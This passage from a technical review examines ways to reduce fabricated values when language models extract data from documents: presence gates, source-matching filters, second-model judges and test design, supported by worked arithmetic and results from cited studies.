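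The wording can also lead a model to confuse a negative finding with missing information. On the emergency form, "certainly not chronic" is a permitted value for "chronic pulmonary disease". If a note rules the disease out, the gate should answer "y" because the note contains information about it, but a model could easily answer "n" because the patient doesn't have it. In their prompt, Sommer and colleagues tell the model to pay attention to negations but don't say which answer a negation calls for. They describe the distinction as a known difficulty. Questions about numbers are less prone to this confusion, though "no patients dropped out" poses the same problem because it gives the number of dropouts as 0.

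### A comparison that the gate lost

The other direct comparison focuses more on numbers, and its results are much worse. Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, tested seven open models on licences for American hydropower plants. They split the licences into 209 passages and looked for 17 fields in each, at least 12 of them numeric, such as minimum river flow and generating capacity. In the one-step version, the model filled in all the fields at once and could enter null. In the gated version, it first answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each field, and only fields marked "no" were dropped.

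The gate lowered F1 for every model. The table shows the four largest.

| Model | F1, one step | F1, gate | Precision, one step | Precision, gate | Recall, one step | Recall, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.551 | 0.235 | 0.629 | 0.134 | 0.490 | 0.994 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.630 | 0.041 | 0.697 | 0.024 | 0.575 | 0.149 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.767 | 0.048 | 0.691 | 0.025 | 0.862 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.702 | 0.051 | 0.586 | 0.029 | 0.875 | 0.224 |

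Qwen 32B went from about 7 correct values in 10 in the one-step version to 1 in 40 in the two-step version. Poor judgement about whether a value is present can hardly explain a drop that large. If the model had answered "yes" every time in the first step, every field would have gone on to extraction, and the results should have resembled those of the one-step version. Something probably went wrong in the second prompt or in the way the software read the answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of the context between prompts, but they don't test this.

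Other figures in the study don't add up either. Yoon and colleagues also had the models check their own extracted values and reject the unsupported ones. Rejecting values can't increase the number of correct ones, yet Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000. With one version of the check, Llama 70B rejected 3.2% of its values. Even if all of those were wrong, its precision could have risen only from 0.586 to 0.605, but the published figure is 0.775. Another model, GPT-4o mini, produced the answer key. The study is a useful warning that a gate can fail badly in practice, but weak evidence about whether presence questions work.

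Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, describe a commercial system that works out which fields a text contains before extracting their values. It got 90.42% of records right, more than any of the leading models they tested in a single step. But it also retries failed extractions and has another model judge the results, so we can't tell how much checking for the fields first contributed.

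### Filters after extraction, and examples

A filter can catch fabrications after extraction as well as before it. ChatExtract's follow-up questions do this, and so do Zabolotnii's rules for the emergency form. In Zabolotnii's system, a model summarises the note and ordinary software turns the summary into form entries. The software accepts "active cancer", for instance, only if the summary has both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy. On the 80 development notes, rules like this cut false positives for four items from 46 to 14. The system scored 0.63 on the hidden test, above Sommer and colleagues' 0.55, but it used a far larger model, so the scores are weak evidence of which kind of filter is better.

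Such rules are harder to write for numbers. The obvious one is to discard any number that doesn't appear in the document. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?*. They extracted two measures of blood flow through narrowed arteries from 1,342 Portuguese reports, most of which gave fewer than three of the ten possible values. The rule did not significantly improve results across the models. It can't catch a number that appears in the report but that the model has assigned to the wrong artery.

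In Sommer and colleagues' study, adding examples to the prompt raised macro-F1 by 0.242 without the gate and by 0.181 with it, several times the gate's own effect. But adding three example reports didn't significantly improve Morgado and colleagues' results, and their best result came from a Llama model without examples.

The difference may lie in what the examples taught. Sommer and colleagues think their examples helped the model recognise positive evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ten training notes contain fewer than 80 values for 134 items, so for at least 50 items the answer must have been "unknown" in all ten examples. The examples probably helped largely by showing the model how often to abstain, which it badly needed to learn because it was filling in nearly everything. In Morgado and colleagues' study, the models may already have abstained well enough for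 more examples to make little difference.

If so, examples and gates have partly the same effect, which would explain why the gate added so little once the prompt included examples. For a model that fabricates often, adding a few labelled documents to the prompt looks like the better first step, as long as some of them lack the requested value. A gate adds a modest benefit to this, and is a reasonable substitute when there are no labelled documents. This advice rests largely on one model and a form with mostly categorical fields. The hydropower study is the only direct test of a gate on numeric fields, and its results are too odd to show whether a gate helps there.

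## How should a pipeline that filters before extracting be designed?

A filter is worth adding when many of the requested values are absent from the document, or when a fabricated value does much more harm than a missing one. It should let doubtful cases through, because later checks can remove a fabricated number but can rarely restore a value the filter has blocked.

### The arithmetic of a gate

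Suppose a company wants to fill 1,000 fields from a set of documents, and the documents don't give the value for 700 of them. (These numbers are illustrative.) In a single pass without a gate, the model fabricates values for 25% of the absent fields, or 175. Of the 300 present fields, it gets 270 right, gets 15 wrong, and omits 15. It returns 460 values, of which 270 are correct, so its precision is about 59%.

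If we add a gate that passes 10% of the absent fields and 94% of the present ones, the model has to extract values for 70 absent fields and 282 present ones. The number of fabrications depends on whether the two steps go wrong on the same fields. If their errors are independent, the model fills 25% of the 70, which is about 18. But a sentence such as "several patients withdrew early" could lead a model both to pass the field and to supply a number. In the worst case the model fills all 70, which would also happen if the form didn't accept null.

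| | Single pass | Gate, independent errors | Gate, all 70 absent fields filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 270 | 254 | 254 |
| Misextractions | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Fabrications | 175 | 18 | 70 |
| Omissions | 15 | 32 | 32 |
| Precision | 59% | 89% | 75% |

Precision improves a lot either way, but the pipeline loses about 16 correct values. This estimate assumes that the gate blocks present fields at random. The loss is smaller if the gate mostly blocks values that the model would have missed anyway. Errors that the gate and the model share are therefore harmful on absent fields but helpful on present ones.

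The result is very different if 950 of the 1,000 fields are present. With the same error rates, a single pass gives 855 correct values and only about 12 fabrications. The gate loses about 51 of the correct values and prevents at most 11 fabrications, or 7 or 8 if the model fills every absent field that passes the gate. Precision rises only from 93% to between 94% and 95%.

A general rule follows. Let a be the share of fields that are absent, F the number of fabrications the gate prevents per absent field, L the number of correct values it loses per present field, and k the harm of a fabrication relative to that of a lost correct value. The gate is worthwhile if

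k × a × F > (1 − a) × L, or equivalently a > L / (L + k × F).

In the example, L is 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054. F is 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225 if the errors are independent and 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 in the worst case. The table gives the share of absent fields above which the gate is worth using.

| Harm of a fabrication compared with a lost value | Independent errors | All passed absent fields filled |
|---|---|---|
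| One fifth | 55% | 64% |
| Equal | 19% | 26% |
| 5 times | 5% | 7% |
| 10 times | 2% | 3% |

Fabricated values probably do more harm than lost ones if the values go straight into an average, but less if someone is searching for rare side effects. The rule also shows that models that rarely fabricate have less need of a gate. If a model fabricates values for only 2% of absent fields, F can't exceed 0.02, and if a fabrication and a lost value are equally harmful, this gate would reduce total harm only if more than 73% of the fields were absent.

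### Do both steps make the same mistakes?

The best evidence on shared errors comes from *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026), which tested 13 models on 614 questions about radiology reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, so a quarter of the questions could not be answered from them. The models answered 17.5% of these unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11.7% to 26.0% across models.

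Sinha and McDonald then tried keeping a model's answer only if one other model had also answered the question. If the two models' errors were independent, this should have reduced false answers from 17.5% to about 3%. For the median pair of models, it reduced them by only 4.9 points, to between 12% and 13%, which is roughly two thirds of the way from independent errors to identical ones. If the worked example fell at the same point, it would have about 52 fabrications and a precision of 79%. Some of the agreement may come from questions that were wrongly labeled unanswerable.

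A larger vote did slightly better. When a model's answer needed support from enough of the other 12 models, the rate of false answers fell by 4.0 points and needless abstentions rose by only 1.0. Overall F1 didn't detectably change, whereas the two-model version lowered it by 0.013. The models that had given the most false answers improved most, with DeepSeek V3.2's rate falling by 14.4 points. But this approach takes 13 model calls per question, and Sinha and McDonald don't recommend it for practical use.

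Two strong models may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automated grading, found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge from different vendors, and only small gains from using them in sequence. Using a different model for the second step is still sensible, but multiplying the two error rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both models will be wrong.

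### Setting up the gate

The gate should have a separate question for each field, because models asked for an overall judgement often miss absent facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of AI-written consultation notes, made flawed copies of notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then measured how often a model scored the flawed copy below the original. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight ways of asking for an overall judgement, the rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for missing ones.

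In a further test on missing facts, an overall judgement scored 0.57. Adding a list of the facts to look for raised the score to 0.63, but most of the gain came from requiring a separate "present" or "absent" verdict for each fact, which raised it to 0.79.

Getting a separate verdict on each field doesn't necessarily require a separate call to the model. In the same study, a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, compared with 24.6% for a pipeline of several calls. The single prompt raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete notes, compared with 2.7% for the pipeline, and cost about a tenth as much per note. It worked only when the model could reason before answering.

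The gate should also have a low bar for passing, but only if later steps can catch the fabrications it lets through. *Intern-Atlas* (2026), which maps how research methods build on one another, uses this approach to classify the references in a paper. It prompts the model to choose a substantive relation over "background" in borderline cases, and later steps remove the false positives. In the worked example, a more lenient gate might pass 99% of present fields and 25% of absent ones. It would lose about 3 correct values instead of 16, but it would leave 44 fabrications if errors were independent and up to 175 if they weren't.

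For the same reason, both steps should allow "not stated" as an answer, as Sommer and colleagues' pipeline did for the emergency department form. Otherwise the model will fabricate a value for every absent field that passes the gate, which is the problem Usman found with GPT-5.5 and required fields. The second prompt should also not mention that the gate found a value, since this would restore the presupposition the gate was meant to remove.

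The pipeline should record "not stated" separately from a technical failure. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes software that does this for case reports about sarcoma, a type of cancer. If the model gives an invalid answer, the software sends it back with the error message, allowing up to three attempts in total. If none is valid, the software leaves the field out of the record and logs the error. If the report doesn't mention a value, the software records it as "unknown". A person can then rerun the failures without rechecking the fields marked "unknown".

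Including an example of an unanswerable question in the prompt also makes models more reluctant to answer, sometimes too reluctant. Sinha and McDonald added such an example to a prompt that already had two answerable ones. False answers fell from 17.1% to 14.3% on average, but needless abstentions rose from 10.5% to 14.2%. The models withdrew about three good answers for every false one removed, and false answers fell in only 7 of the 13 models.

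That is a poor trade for the radiology questions, three quarters of which had answers. With 700 absent fields and 300 present ones, the same rate changes would prevent about 20 fabrications and add about 11 omissions, a trade many users would accept. Sinha and McDonald tested only one such example, a near miss in which the question was about gallbladder stones and the report described a stone in the bile duct. An example in which the information is plainly missing might have a different effect.

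### Checking the number against the source

The simplest aid to checking an extracted number is to require the passage that supports it. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, Bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) tested this on papers about breaking down PET, the plastic used in bottles. F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.780 when the model had to cite the blocks of text behind each record. With three runs per version, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but it agrees with the larger gain from keeping source text in the alloy study.

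Software has to check the citations too. In the full PET dataset, 3.5% of citations pointed to blocks that didn't exist in the paper, mainly because the model had copied identifiers from the example in its prompt. Models could copy numbers from examples in the same way. Morgado and colleagues tried putting implausible values in their examples and having software discard out-of-range answers. This should catch copied numbers, but it did not significantly improve their results.

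Supporting passages can be less reliable than the numbers themselves. *VERDICT* (2026), which extracts chemical data from articles, found 216 of its 235 numbers verbatim in the source. Only 325 of its 653 supporting passages closely matched the text, and 115 shared no eight-word sequence with it. A paraphrased passage may still be accurate, but software can't easily confirm that.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for finding numerical errors in scientific papers:

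1. Two models each extract a number, with a verbatim quotation of at least eight words that contains it.
2. Software keeps only the items on which both models agree.
3. Another model sees the quotation but not the number, and reports which number is printed there.
4. Software accepts the item only if the numbers match, and does any arithmetic itself.

The third step is a good model for the second opinion in an extraction pipeline because the checker isn't shown the number, so it can't simply approve it. The checker should also get the original question and be allowed to answer "not stated". If the question asks for the number of dropouts and the sentence is "120 patients received placebo", it could then report that the sentence doesn't give that number. It would need enough surrounding text to tell which group or date the sentence is about.

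A simpler check is to search the document for the number. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) do this for solar cell data in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*. If the model extracts an efficiency of 21.3%, their software looks for "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". It also recognises changes of unit, such as 548 millivolts for 0.548 volts. If it finds no match, it removes the value. Without these alternative forms, the search would delete many correct values, but each form added makes an accidental match more likely. The search would also delete correct values that the model had calculated, so a pipeline that needs calculated values should extract the inputs and do the arithmetic in software.

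The best measured results for source matching come from legal citations. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract the legal issues and citations from Italian tax judgments. Their software deleted any citation it couldn't find in the judgment. It looked for the same wording, then for the same standard identifier, and then for the number of the law or decision with the year within 100 characters. Two tax lawyers checked the output for 50 judgments.

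| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 264 | 228 |
| Hallucinated | 31 | 2 |
| Hallucination rate | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Valid citations lost | – | 7 of 233 |

The two hallucinations that remained were court decisions that named the wrong court but had a number and year that happened to appear together in the judgment. Twenty of the 31 hallucinations were supposed legal principles rather than invented case or statute numbers, and 12 of those 20 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't recognised principles. The software caught such phrases with a list of 182 accepted principles. Excluding the supposed principles, the initial hallucination rate was only 4.7%.

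Ordinary figures are harder to check this way. A decision number and year form a distinctive combination, but "18" could appear in a long trial report as an age, a table number or a percentage. This may be one reason the same kind of search did not significantly help Morgado and colleagues.

A search also misses real numbers placed in the wrong field, which made up 15 of the 235 numbers (about 6%) in *VERDICT*. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses the term "phantom metric" for an extreme form of this error, in which a model attaches a real number to a measure it made up.

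Known relationships between values can reveal some of these errors. A solar cell's efficiency depends on its current, voltage and fill factor, a measure of how close its output comes to a theoretical maximum. In the units that Shabih and colleagues use,

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100.

With a current density of 24, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80%, the efficiency should be 21.1%. If the model takes a voltage of 1.05 from another cell in the same paper, the formula gives 20.2%. The software discards a record if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 points, so it would discard this one. For a clinical trial, it could check that the number of patients who completed the trial plus the number who dropped out equals the number randomised.

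### A second model as judge

Where no formula applies, another model can compare the extracted record with the document. In the PET study, GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the data and GPT-OSS-120B checked each field against the full paper. Bin Javaid and colleagues reviewed 112 records by hand and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's verdict on 96 (85.7%).

That figure probably understates how often the judge was right, because the sample deliberately included all 51 records on which the judge and a simpler automatic check had disagreed. The judge was right on 43 of them. Bin Javaid and colleagues also confirmed all 49 sampled records that both methods had accepted. Both had rejected the remaining 12, and the published totals imply that the judge was right on only 4 of those. If the 49 are typical, the judge was right on about 95% of the 296 records in the benchmark, but many of its rejections were wrong.

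The judge's corrections show the same pattern. Of the 120 that the researchers reviewed, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable value with another, and 4 were wrong. So although the judge accepted 67.5% of the 3,942 records in the full dataset as written, the other 32.5% did not necessarily contain errors. It most often corrected the masses of catalyst and solvent. Authors often give a mass once in the text and then vary it through ratios in a table, so the model has to combine the two.

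Because of the false alarms, bin Javaid and colleagues publish the corrections alongside the original data instead of applying them automatically. Similarly, a "no" from the gate could mark a value for review rather than block it. In the worked example, the model would extract values for all 1,000 fields, and a reviewer would get about 120 to 175 marked values, including the 16 correct ones that the gate would otherwise have blocked. This requires more extraction, since the ordinary gate passes only about 350 fields to the second step.

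### Why a blocked value is hard to recover

When the gate wrongly blocks a field, the software never requests the value, so the later steps have no number or quotation to check. The resulting blank looks the same as a correct one. In the worked example, the gate blocks 648 fields, only 18 of which are present in the document.

Checking all the blanks again would let many absent fields back in. A second gate with the same error rates and independent errors would recover about 17 of the 18 present fields, but it would also pass 63 of the 630 absent ones. That amounts to lowering the first gate's threshold, but with twice the computation. If the second gate shared the first one's errors, as Sinha and McDonald's results suggest it often would, it would recover fewer than 17.

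Most of the checks described above can only delete or correct values the model has already extracted. Piccioli and colleagues' model found about 1.5 legal issues per judgment where the experts found about 2, and the citation filter couldn't recover the missing ones. Bin Javaid and colleagues similarly say that their judge can't find experiments that the extraction missed. A judge could in principle look for missing values, but models did this poorly in the study of consultation notes. The researchers think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine.

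### Testing the pipeline

A test requires documents in which people have labelled every field as present or absent and recorded the value if there is one. It is worth having two people label each document and settle their differences, because people often disagree. When Shabih and colleagues had 13 solar cell researchers extract data by hand, all of them agreed in only 13% of cases.

The absent fields should preferably be ones that real documents already lack, because a value deleted from a complete document often remains elsewhere in it. In the study of consultation notes, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a test labels a field as absent when its value is still in the document, it will count a correct answer as a fabrication.

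Both steps should run on every test field, including those the gate blocks. This shows how many blocked values the model would have got right and how much the two steps' errors overlap. In the worked example, the model fills 25% of all absent fields in a single pass. If it also fills about 25% of the absent fields that pass the gate, the errors are independent. If it fills nearly all of them, the two steps share most of their errors.

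The test should count each kind of error separately and distinguish omissions at the gate from omissions during extraction, because a single score can hide large differences. Among the models Sinha and McDonald tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had almost the same F1 (0.717 and 0.710), but gave false answers to 11.7% and 22.7% of the unanswerable questions. Morgado and colleagues score in stages, checking first whether the output has the right format, then whether the model detected a value, and then whether the value is correct. *ExtractBench*, the benchmark for PDF files, distinguishes a field that the model explicitly left empty from one that is missing from its output, which helps to find technical failures.

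Small tests can be misleading. If the gate passes 10% of 100 absent fields, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 400 fields, the margin falls to about 3 points, but only about 40 of those fields would reach extraction, so the share the model then fills would have a margin of about 13 points. The margins are wider if many fields come from the same few documents.

Developers should also choose the prompts and the gate's threshold on one set of documents and measure the result on another. In the study of consultation notes, a prompt found by automatic search scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 new consultations, it scored 2.3 points lower than the original.

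Finally, precision depends on the share of absent fields, so a result from a balanced test has to be recalculated for the real documents. With 500 absent and 500 present fields, the single pass in the worked example would have 75% precision, and the gated version with independent errors would have 92%. With 700 absent fields, the same error rates give 59% and 89%.
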